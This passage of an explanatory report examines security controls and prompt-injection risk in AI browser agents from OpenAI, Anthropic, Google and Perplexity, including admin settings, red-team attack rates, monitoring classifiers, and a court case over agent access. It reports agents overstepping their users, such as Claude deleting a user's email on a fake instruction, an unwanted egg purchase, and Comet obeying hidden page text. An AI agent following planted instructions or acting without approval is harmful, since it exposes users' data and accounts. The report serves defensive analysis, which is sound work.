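OpenAI improved the logs over the following year. In December 2025, it introduced append-only log files, which nobody can edit afterwards, and added records of sign-ins, changes to workspace settings and Codex use. OpenAI launched workspace agents in April 2026 and gave administrators a record of every agent's configuration, updates and runs, as well as the ability to suspend an agent. Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring software, now says it can check data including Codex's tool calls, queries to connected apps and the results.

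It is less clear whether the logs cover each page and click in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide to copying the logs into a database, lists separate logs for apps, Codex, custom agents and conversations, but no log named for browsing. OpenAI may record browser actions in one of these. Fivetran also warns that it can fetch only the last 30 days of several of the logs, so a company that starts copying them after it discovers a theft may miss the relevant entries.

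### Atlas had fewer controls

OpenAI made Atlas available to Enterprise and Edu members only if an administrator enabled it, but Business workspaces got it automatically. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, administrators could control little else as late as June 2026, eight months after the launch. Atlas sent nothing to the Compliance API and had no blocklist or allowlist of its own. OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO attestations, in which outside auditors examine a company's security controls, did not cover Atlas.

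A single switch controlled agent mode in both ChatGPT and Atlas, so an Enterprise administrator could not turn it off only in Atlas. In ChatGPT, the agent used a remote browser and started without employees' logins. To keep the agent away from those logins, the administrator had to disable Atlas or turn off agent mode in both products.

OpenAI told organizations not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data, and recommended a small pilot with test data. The advice was clear and sensible, but it fits poorly with turning Atlas on for every Business workspace. A small accounting firm on the Business plan handles confidential data every day, and may have nobody assigned to read OpenAI's security pages.

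### How ChatGPT Work changed the default

In 2025, OpenAI left ChatGPT agent off unless an administrator turned it on. It reversed that default for ChatGPT Work. On the web and on phones, Work was off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces for a two-week preview that began on July 9, 2026, then turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out.

OpenAI kept a stricter default for event-triggered tasks, which other people can start by sending an email or Slack message. These tasks became available to organizations on August 25 and stay off until an administrator enables them.

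On September 3, OpenAI gave administrators much finer control over how the desktop app uses browsers and other programs. They can now:

- allow or block websites themselves, without asking OpenAI;
- restrict uploads, downloads and access to browsing history;
- control whether a model may review requests in the user's place;
- limit how long an employee's approval of a site lasts;
- allow or block particular Mac and Windows programs.

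These policies address several of the risks that Work introduced two months earlier. OpenAI describes the policies as controls for supported desktop software, so they may not apply to the cloud browser.

Another change made roles easier to misconfigure. Since August 13, members have had every permission that any of their ordinary roles grants. If one role denies Work and another grants it, the member can use Work. If an administrator turns a feature off for the finance role, an accountant who also belongs to a company-wide pilot group with access to that feature can still use it.

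### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026, for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI aimed it at a small number of people who face advanced threats, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and said most users did not need it. In June, it extended the mode to Business and personal accounts, including free ones. The mode is off by default on every plan.

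OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting removes or restricts:

- ChatGPT can read only cached web pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored.
- Agent mode and deep research stop working.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, can't access the network.

Restricting ChatGPT to cached pages protects against attacks that put stolen data in a web address. When ChatGPT reads a cached copy, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the stolen data doesn't reach the attacker's server.

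Lockdown Mode restricts only one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. ChatGPT can still use private data from uploaded files and memory, and instructions planted in a file or cached page could still make it give a wrong answer.

The mode does not affect Codex's network access, and OpenAI's help page doesn't specify what it does to ChatGPT Work. In a managed workspace, it does not automatically disable connected apps, because some companies depend on them, so the administrator has to decide which apps and actions are safe enough to keep. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and write actions when these conflict with its protections.

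Personal users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which makes it more practical to leave on the rest of the time. But someone frustrated by an outdated search result may turn it off in a chat that contains sensitive data. A member of a managed workspace can't leave a Lockdown Mode role without a workspace owner's help.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels. They mark certain settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and did so in Atlas until it closed, but they don't remove any capabilities. In Codex, for example, the label appears where a developer can turn on internet access, with an explanation of what will change and when the access is appropriate. The developer can also limit Codex to chosen domains on the same screen.

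### Letting a finance team read but not send

Suppose a company on the Enterprise plan wants its finance team to ask ChatGPT about contracts and invoices in Google Drive. The team must not be able to send email through ChatGPT or browse the open web with it. No single switch does all of this, so the administrator has to combine several:

1. **Apps:** The administrator enables Google Drive for the finance role and leaves Gmail, Outlook and Slack disabled.
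2. **Actions:** Google Drive's action control is set to read-only. The administrator also chooses to disable actions that OpenAI adds later until someone has reviewed them, because an update could otherwise add a way to share files.
3. **Browsing:** The team gets a Lockdown Mode role, which limits it to cached pages. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that these restrictions can apply even when an ordinary role grants the capability.
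4. **Other agents:** The administrator turns off Work and Codex in every ordinary role that team members hold, since Lockdown Mode does not clearly cover the first and does not restrict the second's network access.
5. **Files:** In Google Drive itself, the company gives each employee access only to the folders they need. ChatGPT can't open a file through the app if the employee isn't allowed to open it.

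Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions for ChatGPT to send the payroll file to an outside address. This setup protects the file even if the model follows those instructions, because the model has no tool for sending email and can't open the attacker's website. It may not be able to read the payroll file either.

The invoice could still make ChatGPT report that a manager had approved it for payment, so someone should check approvals in the accounting system. The team also loses useful functions, such as having ChatGPT look up today's exchange rate or do deep research on a new tax rule. That trade-off seems reasonable for a team that handles payroll and bank details.

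### Why organizations and individuals get different defaults

OpenAI has usually given Enterprise customers the most cautious defaults. Its Business defaults are often closer to those for individual subscribers.

| Feature | Enterprise | Business | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Off | Available | Available on Plus and Pro |
| Atlas, 2025 | Off | On | Available to everyone |
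| Connected apps | Off | On | Available, and the user connects each account |
| Workspace agents, April 2026 | Off | On | Not offered |
| ChatGPT Work on the web, July 2026 | Off for two weeks, then on | Available | Available on plans above Go |
| Lockdown Mode | Off, and an administrator can assign it | Off, and a member can turn it on | Off, and the user can turn it on |

One exception to the pattern is write access in the Google and Microsoft apps, which was initially turned off for both Business and Enterprise. Twelve days later, OpenAI added new Google Drive actions and turned them on for Business only.

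OpenAI's release notes don't explain the differences, but contracts are one of several likely reasons. OpenAI makes security and compliance commitments to Enterprise customers, and it warned them that these did not cover Atlas. If it had turned Atlas on automatically, employees could have put company data into a product those commitments didn't cover, without anyone deciding to allow it.

Regulation is one reason administrators may need to switch a feature off. OpenAI's healthcare customers, for example, must not use event-triggered tasks for protected health information, because the agreement that governs such data does not cover those tasks. A hospital needs time to set rules like this before its staff find the feature.

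Large organizations also tend to have more valuable data and more people to protect it. An employee's account may have access to shared mailboxes and thousands of customer records, so one successful injection can harm many people who never used the agent. A company with a security department can review a feature before enabling it, but a small business might never look at the setting. At its *Admin Roundtable*, an event for administrators, OpenAI asks participants which Work and Codex capabilities they want but have not approved. This suggests that security and legal teams hold features back, and that OpenAI wants to help them approve more.

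Enterprise probably has stricter defaults than Business more because of its customers' contracts and security staff than because of the value of their data, since small law firms and clinics also hold confidential information. As a result, the users with the least security support tend to get the loosest defaults. Those defaults let the assistant work immediately, but an individual user has no administrator to notice if data leaks from their inbox.

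### Whether to block AI browsers

In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. The report advised that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*. The University of Hong Kong's data protection office passed on the warning on December 16 in HKU's *Gartner* (2025).

Gartner argued that the browsers' default settings put convenience ahead of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the dangers it had in mind: prompt injection, agents that book the wrong flight at the company's expense or give an employee's password to a phishing site, and employees who have the browser complete their mandatory security training. Gartner expected mistakes by agents to remain a concern, and thought that organizations with little tolerance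 for risk might need to block the browsers for longer.

For Atlas, this advice was close to OpenAI's own. OpenAI kept the browser off for Enterprise customers and told them not to use it with confidential data, so a company that followed its guidance would already have blocked Atlas for most everyday work.

Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security-training company, replied that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable long-term strategies". He wanted companies to assess the AI service behind each browser and adopt the products gradually. Critics of bans can also argue that employees will use unapproved tools instead, which the company can neither configure nor log. Security Arsenal, a security company, tells its clients to assume that staff in marketing, engineering and finance are already installing the ChatGPT desktop app faster than anyone can write a policy. It recommends finding out who has the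 app before setting rules.

That is good practical advice, but it isn't evidence that bans make unapproved use more common, because staff may install new tools just as quickly where no ban exists. If a company enforces a ban on its own computers, it should at least stop agents from using the logins on those machines, although an employee can still paste a contract into a chatbot at home.

Blocking the browser agent also became harder when OpenAI closed Atlas. A company could block Atlas, a separate program, without blocking ChatGPT. Now the browser agent is part of the ChatGPT desktop app and is also available through an extension in Chrome, which many employees already use. A company that wants ChatGPT without the browser agent has to manage OpenAI's settings and keep checking them as OpenAI adds features.

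## How Anthropic, Google and Perplexity released their browser agents

Gartner's advice applied to every AI browser, and other companies also let agents use people's logins. In the second half of 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a browser called Comet, Anthropic tested an extension for Google's Chrome, and Google described the safeguards for its own Chrome agent. All three agents work in a browser on the user's own computer, where accounts may already be open. They therefore share the main danger of Atlas's logged-in mode, which is that text on one site can steer what the agent does on another.

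### Anthropic: Claude for Chrome

Anthropic released Claude for Chrome as a pilot in August 2025. The extension lets Anthropic's model, Claude, read the page a user is on, click, type and fill in forms. In its announcement, Anthropic said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before it could make the extension generally available.

During the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from some kinds of website, including financial services and pirated content, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. OpenAI had trained Operator to refuse bank transfers, but that works only if the model recognizes the request. Blocking banks' websites doesn't rely on the model's judgment, though it does require a complete list of banks. Users could also grant or revoke Claude's access to individual sites. Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing something, buying something or sharing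 personal data, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

Anthropic published the results of its attack tests with the pilot, which OpenAI did not do when it released Atlas two months later. Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Its safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6 percent to 11.2 percent. In one attack that succeeded without them, a fake email told Claude to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

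The safeguards probably helped, but the test was small. Even if all 123 cases were independent, the true rate with safeguards could be from about 7 to 18 percent, and cases built from the same scenario are not independent. Both figures also come from autonomous mode, in which the extension acts without human intervention and which Anthropic did not recommend. Willison (2025) still considered 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine how releasing such an agent could be a good idea.

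Anthropic released an improved version in November 2025. It added probes that look for likely prompt injections in the pages and emails Claude reads, and warn the model when they find one. Anthropic tested this version against an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

Anthropic opened its Claude in Chrome extension to all paid plans as a beta in December 2025 and made it generally available to those plans in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against its newest models, even without the probes. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The new results count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes never opens the page that contains the hidden instructions.

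| Model and safeguards | Successful attacks in the new test |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025), no added safeguards | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with the probes of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 (2026), no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with current probes and an action checker | 0% |
| Fable 5 (2026) with current probes and an action checker | 0.3% |

The second row shows that the best safeguards Anthropic had at the November release stopped only about one in 20 of these attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attackers may not have known these techniques then, but people who installed the extension that month had less protection than they might have assumed. Most of the later improvement came from the model, and the rest came from added safeguards.

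Anthropic did not give the number of attacks in its announcement. Fable 5's rate of 0.3 percent implies at least 286 attempts, because one success in a smaller test would have rounded to a higher figure. If Opus 5 faced a similar number, its true rate could be as high as about 1 percent despite its score of zero. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all to be low severity.

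With the general release, Anthropic also reduced supervision by replacing the required approval for each of Claude's actions with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The classifier compares each step, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Anthropic uses the same mechanism in its coding agent.

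This resembles the auto-review mode in ChatGPT Work's desktop app, but Anthropic chose a looser default. Its automatic approval is on unless users switch it off, while OpenAI's users have to enable auto-review. Anthropic also published attack rates with its classifier running, whereas OpenAI gave no error rate for its reviewing model. Neither company reported in its announcement how often its checker lets through a mistake that involves no attacker, such as an order for the wrong item.

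### Google: an agent that Chrome fences in

Google published its security design while Chrome's agent features were still in preview. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Google's Gemini model plans the agent's actions and that reading web pages makes the model "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions. Google therefore surrounded the model with two safeguards that should still work after an attacker has manipulated it.

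Chrome can restrict which sites the agent may read and which it may act on. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, also checks every action. Someone might ask the agent to collect the ingredients from a recipe and put them in a supermarket cart. Under the full design, this would work roughly as follows:

1. Gemini proposes to open the recipe site. A gating function, which never sees any untrusted web content, decides whether the site is relevant to the task.
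2. Chrome adds the recipe site to a read-only list, so the agent can read the page but can't click or type there. The supermarket goes on a second list of sites where the agent can also act.
3. Chrome hides the parts of the page that come from unrelated sites, such as banner ads.
4. While Gemini plans, a classifier scans the page for planted instructions and can stop any action based on them.
5. Gemini proposes to add flour to the cart. The critic sees a description of this action, but not the page, and approves or vetoes it. After a veto, Gemini has to plan again, and repeated failures can return control to the user.
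6. At the checkout, the agent pauses so that the user can approve the payment or complete it.

If the recipe contained instructions to send the user's home address to an attacker's website, the gating function should reject that site as irrelevant. The agent could not easily hide the address in a web link either, because Chrome restricts links written by the model to known public ones. The attacker also couldn't have the agent post the address as a comment under the recipe, because the agent can't type on a read-only site. ChatGPT Work has no documented equivalent of this read-only restriction.

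However, Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the list of sites where the agent can both read and act. It had yet to add the separate read-only list, which stops the comment attack. Parker wrote that it was hard to get the balance right without seeing how the limits interfered with people's tasks, and that Google would adjust them to reduce unnecessary friction. OpenAI gives a similar reason for releasing its agents in stages.

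The critic doesn't see the page, so attackers can't plant instructions there for it to read, but it also can't tell whether the page misled Gemini. For example, if a fake review persuaded Gemini to choose a badly made T-shirt, the critic would probably approve adding it to the cart, because that matches the user's request. As Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Chrome prepares to deploy AI ‘agents’* puts it, the critic is "essentially another model", and it can make mistakes of its own.

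Anthropic had described banks as off limits in its pilot, but Google's Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or personal medical information. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, and it does not expose the password to the model. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. The word "try" is appropriate because this safeguard partly depends on a model correctly identifying those actions.

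Google gave no attack success rate in the post, though it must have one, since it builds malicious test sites automatically and measures how often attacks succeed to judge each software change. It offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. That was a better use of a bounty than OpenAI's, which focused on biological misuse when ChatGPT agent launched.

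### Perplexity: Comet

Perplexity released Comet on July 9, 2025, eight days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. The first users were subscribers to Max, Perplexity's most expensive plan at $200 a month, and some people from a waitlist. On October 2, Perplexity made the browser free for everyone, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout*.

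Comet's agent, the Assistant, could act wherever the user was logged in, including on email and banking sites (The Decoder, *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*). It needed confirmation for some actions, including sending email, changing a calendar and placing an order (Evoke Security, 2025). Comet also notified users when it detected something suspicious.

Perplexity had good reason to expect attacks on its Comet browser. Before the launch, it hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers used four prompt injection techniques to extract private information from a user's Gmail account.

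On July 25, 16 days after the release, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported another injection flaw to Perplexity. According to Brave's *Agentic Browser Security*, Comet passed the text of a page to its model without separating it from the user's request, so a request to summarize a page could lead the Assistant to follow instructions hidden in the page. All language models have trouble telling a user's request from other text, but Comet apparently didn't mark which was which. Swipe Insight reported in *Perplexity Comet AI browser vulnerable to indirect prompt injection attack* that Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, Brave found it incomplete the next day, and the flaw appeared to be patched on August 13.

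The security company LayerX later reported a flaw it called CometJacking. A specially written link could make the Assistant collect data from the user's connected services, such as email and calendar, and expose it. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier cited this as a reason why AI systems "are not ready to be personal assistants".

Perplexity then developed BrowseSafe, a detector that looks for malicious instructions in web pages, and built a test set of realistic pages with comments, banners and hidden elements. AiNews' *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents* gives the detector's F1 score as about 0.91. F1 combines recall and precision in one number, so a score of 0.91 could mean that the detector catches 91 percent of attacks and 91 percent of its alarms are right, or that it catches 85 percent of attacks with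 very few false alarms. The score doesn't measure how often attacks on Comet succeed, because the model may ignore an instruction that the detector misses, and the user may refuse to confirm the action.

Perplexity also gave users a visible record of what the Assistant clicks and where it scrolls, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. This record helps someone who is watching or checks afterwards, but it doesn't by itself stop the Assistant from doing anything.

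Two Comet users sued Perplexity in a proposed class action filed on November 27, 2026. They allege that the browser kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

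When someone asks Comet to buy a product on Amazon, they give the Assistant permission to use their account, but Amazon has not given it permission. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the Amazon store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

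Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

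On appeal, Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about who was visiting Amazon's site. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* summarizes the arguments. Perplexity said that its machines never entered Amazon's systems, and compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so Perplexity was responsible for what the Assistant did. The autofill comparison seems weak to me, since autofill doesn't choose which product to buy. But the user does start the task, and the browser runs on the user's machine.

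The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sided with Perplexity on August 4, 2026. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so the user was accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. It was the first federal appeals ruling on the issue, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. On September 10, the court rejected another Amazon attempt to stop the Assistant, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

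The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the evidence before them, so it does not give users a right to send agents wherever they like. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and publishes the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, pointed out that Amazon might therefore bring claims against Perplexity's users.

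*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had turned to contract law in an amended complaint. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that unauthorized agents violate conditions its customers accepted. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. It complains that agents skip the personalized parts of its pages, and Perplexity has accused it of wanting to keep shoppers looking at ads.

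In the latest ruling, a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, December 1, 2026). So far, a user's permission has been enough to defeat Amazon's hacking claim at a preliminary stage, but Amazon can still block agents and sue on other grounds.

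The reasoning may also help some agents more than others. Atlas ran on the user's own computer, as Comet does on a desktop. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work runs on a remote machine, so OpenAI could not as easily argue that only the user's computer had visited the shop. If courts care about that difference, the cloud browser could be harder to defend, even though it is safer because it starts without the user's logins. It does identify itself, which lets a site refuse it.

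### Whether competition explains the shared direction

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all gave agents access to the accounts of more people, and Anthropic and OpenAI also let a model approve actions that a person used to approve. Competition is an obvious explanation. In about five months, Perplexity released Comet, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Anthropic began its pilot, Perplexity made Comet free, OpenAI released Atlas and Google published its design for Chrome. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Makes AI-Powered Browser Available to All at No Cost* said that the free release would help Perplexity compete with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

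That evidence is circumstantial. The companies' models may have become good enough to use a browser at about the same time. Perplexity cited demand, claiming that millions of people had joined its waitlist, and Anthropic attributed its general release to better defenses. Companies rarely announce that they loosened a safeguard because a rival did, so their silence doesn't show that competition played no part. Internal documents showing that a company launched earlier or dropped a limit in response to a competitor would be much stronger evidence.

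The companies also moved at different speeds. Perplexity opened Comet to everyone 50 days after its first disclosed flaw appeared to be fixed. Anthropic, which had the same rivals, opened only a beta to paying subscribers about four months after its pilot began, and didn't declare the extension generally available until 2026. Companies evidently had some choice about how quickly to proceed, despite the competition.

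I think competition probably explains the timing and the prices better than it explains why permissions widened. An agent is more useful when it can use existing logins and interrupts the user less often, so even a company without rivals would want to loosen limits on both. Competition can also improve security, as when Brave found the flaw in Comet while comparing its own planned agent with existing products.

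### Why the attack rates can't be ranked

OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77 percent of the time, and Anthropic's red-team attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without added safeguards 3.8 percent of the time. The tests differed too much for these similar rates to show that the models are equally safe. OpenAI had also used its attacker's attacks to train Sol's defenses, while Anthropic used attacks from professional red-teamers and left out those that never reached the model.

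The same model can get different results depending on which attacks are tested. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 let through none of the attacks in Anthropic's old test but 3.8 percent of those in the new one.

The number of attempts counted together affects the rate too. The same agent could have a reported rate of 3.8 percent for single tries or about 32 percent for sets of ten independent tries (1 − 0.962^10). Companies also test different combinations of safeguards. Anthropic's rate for Opus 5 falls from 3.8 percent to zero when the probes and classifier are on, while Perplexity's F1 score measures only a detector.

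The results in the table below are not a ranking, because a fair ranking would require an outside tester to run the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, on each product as users receive it.

| | Claude for Chrome | Gemini agent in Chrome | Comet | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Pilot, August 2025 | In preview by December 2025 | $200-a-month plan and some of the waitlist, July 2025 | Free browser, with the agent on paid plans, October 2025 |
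| Limits on sites | Financial and some other sites blocked in the pilot, plus permissions for each site | Only sites relevant to the task, and a prompt before sensitive ones | Could act on email and banking sites | Watch mode on some sensitive sites, and an optional logged-out mode |
| Actions needing approval | Publishing, buying and sharing personal data in the pilot | Purchases, payments, messages and use of saved passwords | Emails, calendar changes and orders | "Many important actions" |
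| Published result | 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them in 2025; 0% to 0.3% on a newer test in 2026 | No attack rate in the design post | F1 of about 0.91 for the detector | No new attack rate at launch |
| Later change | Beta on all paid plans in December 2025, then general release in 2026 with automatic approval by a classifier | Separate read-only list planned | Free for everyone from October 2025 | Closed in 2026 and replaced by ChatGPT Work |

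## What evidence supported each expansion

OpenAI's system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent included tests of the agents themselves. For most later expansions, OpenAI offered less specific evidence, such as tests of the underlying model or a description of the safeguards.

| Expansion | What OpenAI widened | Evidence published with it | Did the evidence test this product? | What that evidence left out |
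|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | The starting point, a supervised browser agent on a $200 plan | Its own system card | Yes | How often Operator asked for confirmation unnecessarily |
| Operator on o3, May 2025 | A more capable model that refused less | An addendum repeating the January tests | Yes | The number of financial transactions tested |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A terminal, connectors and a $20 plan | Its own system card | The model, without the full set of defenses | How many attacks the new monitors caught |
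| Write access, from September 2025 | Changes to connected accounts | Approval rules and warnings, besides general tests of OpenAI's models | The model at most | How often ChatGPT failed to ask before an important change |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | Payment inside the chat | A description of the confirmations and payment tokens | No | Rates of mistaken orders and manipulated recommendations |
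| Atlas, October 2025 | The user's own logins | A list of limits and a reference to ChatGPT agent's card | No | Attack rates in logged-in mode |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Local files, other programs and tasks that outsiders can trigger | The system card for GPT-5.6 | The model | Results for the whole product, with its other safeguards running |
| Cloud browser sign-in, by November 2026 | Accounts the user signs in to | A description of the login form and phishing check | No | How often a planted instruction could misuse a signed-in account |

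For Atlas, OpenAI cited "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming" and pointed to the ChatGPT agent system card. The card does not include the number of hours outside testers spent on prompt injection or their results.

Some of the card's results probably applied to Atlas, because OpenAI had built the new agent from the old one. A model that follows a planted instruction in a remote browser will probably follow one in a local browser too. But users were more likely to have their bank and email open in Atlas, so the same mistake could do more harm. The agent's poor scores on data theft supported offering logged-out mode more than they supported releasing logged-in mode.

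### What OpenAI published later

Two months after the Atlas launch, OpenAI published its account of the automated attacker. This was much closer to a test of the product, but it didn't include success rates.

The evidence on write access includes OpenAI's tests of how well its models resist attacks that arrive through connectors. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, resisted 64.9 percent of them. OpenAI first gave ordinary apps write access at about that time, which makes this result more worrying than anything in the release notes. The figure doesn't account for the approval rules and monitors around the model, which may have stopped many of the attacks that the model missed.

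Blockchain News also describes a safeguard that checks what an agent is about to transmit. The user sees the information and has to confirm, or ChatGPT blocks the action. The safeguard reportedly covers both Atlas and ChatGPT apps. If it works as described, it would help prevent the theft of a password reset code, but users can't tell from a description how many thefts it would miss.

OpenAI added results from its newer automated attacker to the GPT-5.6 card 25 days after it launched ChatGPT Work. People who started using Work in July had to decide what to connect to it without seeing those results.

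Willison called Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product". According to a summary of his tests by news.baeke.info (2026), he found the documentation so sparse that he asked the agent to list its 223 tools and 44 skills, and OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against prompt injection. These gaps make independent testing harder, because a tester who doesn't know what an agent can do may overlook the most dangerous combination of tools.

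OpenAI may have run good tests of all these products and kept the results private, in which case its decisions had better support than the table suggests. But it told Atlas users to weigh the tradeoffs themselves, and they could do so using only the information it had published.

### The argument from a quiet record

Months of use without a known disaster might seem to fill some of these gaps. The argument would go like this:

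1. Many people have used the agents.
2. If the agents had done serious harm, someone would have noticed.
3. People have noticed little harm.
4. Therefore the risk is low enough to give the agents wider access.

This argument is a reconstruction. OpenAI does not make it in its system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent or in its two main posts on Atlas, though it may have done so elsewhere. Some of its statements come close. In the Operator card, OpenAI said it would monitor a limited group of users and address emerging risks "before broader release". It later said it might revisit watch mode in ChatGPT agent, based partly on "what we learn from deployment". A few months without incident are one kind of evidence from deployment, so OpenAI needs some view of how strong that evidence is.

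OpenAI's December post on Atlas suggests that the company doesn't consider attacks already seen in real use to be enough evidence. OpenAI wanted to find new attacks "before they show up in the wild", and it retrained the agent without waiting for one to harm someone.

It is hard to tell how many people have used the agents. In September 2025, OpenAI said that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, but most of them may have only chatted. Instant Checkout had so few merchants that a lack of reported fraud would be very weak evidence of its safety.

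Some harms from agents are easier to notice than others. Geoffrey Fowler learned of his agent's unwanted egg purchase within minutes because his phone alerted him to the charge. Someone whose agent leaks a private email gets no such alert. If a thief uses the email three months later, the victim may have no reason to suspect the agent.

Atlas could make this kind of theft harder to trace. *ChatGPT Atlas Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, says that the agent's browsing history stayed on the user's computer and that nothing checked it for anomalies. It also reports that University of Washington researchers had demonstrated data theft between websites through agent mode. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but it does not add to the count of victims.

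OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes ChatGPT agent as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm, and reports no actual harm. The entry is limited evidence because an AI system generated it from four news articles, the last of which appeared 25 days after the launch. The articles covered warnings about the agent and did not investigate whether it had harmed anyone. The OECD says the monitor's contents should not be treated as its official view.

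Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the main warning, urging users to limit the agent's permissions and keep it away from high-stakes tasks and personal data for the time being. People who followed his advice had little for an attacker to steal, so their uneventful sessions are weak evidence of what would happen to someone who connected everything.

### What a million quiet sessions can show

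If each session independently has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, and people notice every harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A clean record becomes surprising when *p* is so large that the chance of seeing no harm falls below 5 percent. To find that point, set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a million sessions passed without harm, the true rate of harm would be, with 95 percent confidence, at most about three in a million.

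That would be an excellent result for an agent, but it assumes that people notice every harmful session. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the chance that a session causes a noticed harm is *p* × *d*, and the limit on *p* becomes about 3/(*nd*). With a million sessions and a *d* of 1 percent, the limit is 3/(1,000,000 × 0.01), or 0.0003, so up to 300 of the sessions could have done harm.

If there were 300 harmful sessions and each had a 1 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that none were discovered would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

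More use doesn't reduce the number of harmful sessions that could go unnoticed. With ten million sessions in which nobody noticed harm, instead of one million, the possible rate of harm would be a tenth as high, but the total could still be 300. That limit depends only on *d*, the share of harms people notice. If they notice 10 percent, up to 30 harmful sessions could go unnoticed, and if they notice 0.1 percent, up to 3,000 could.

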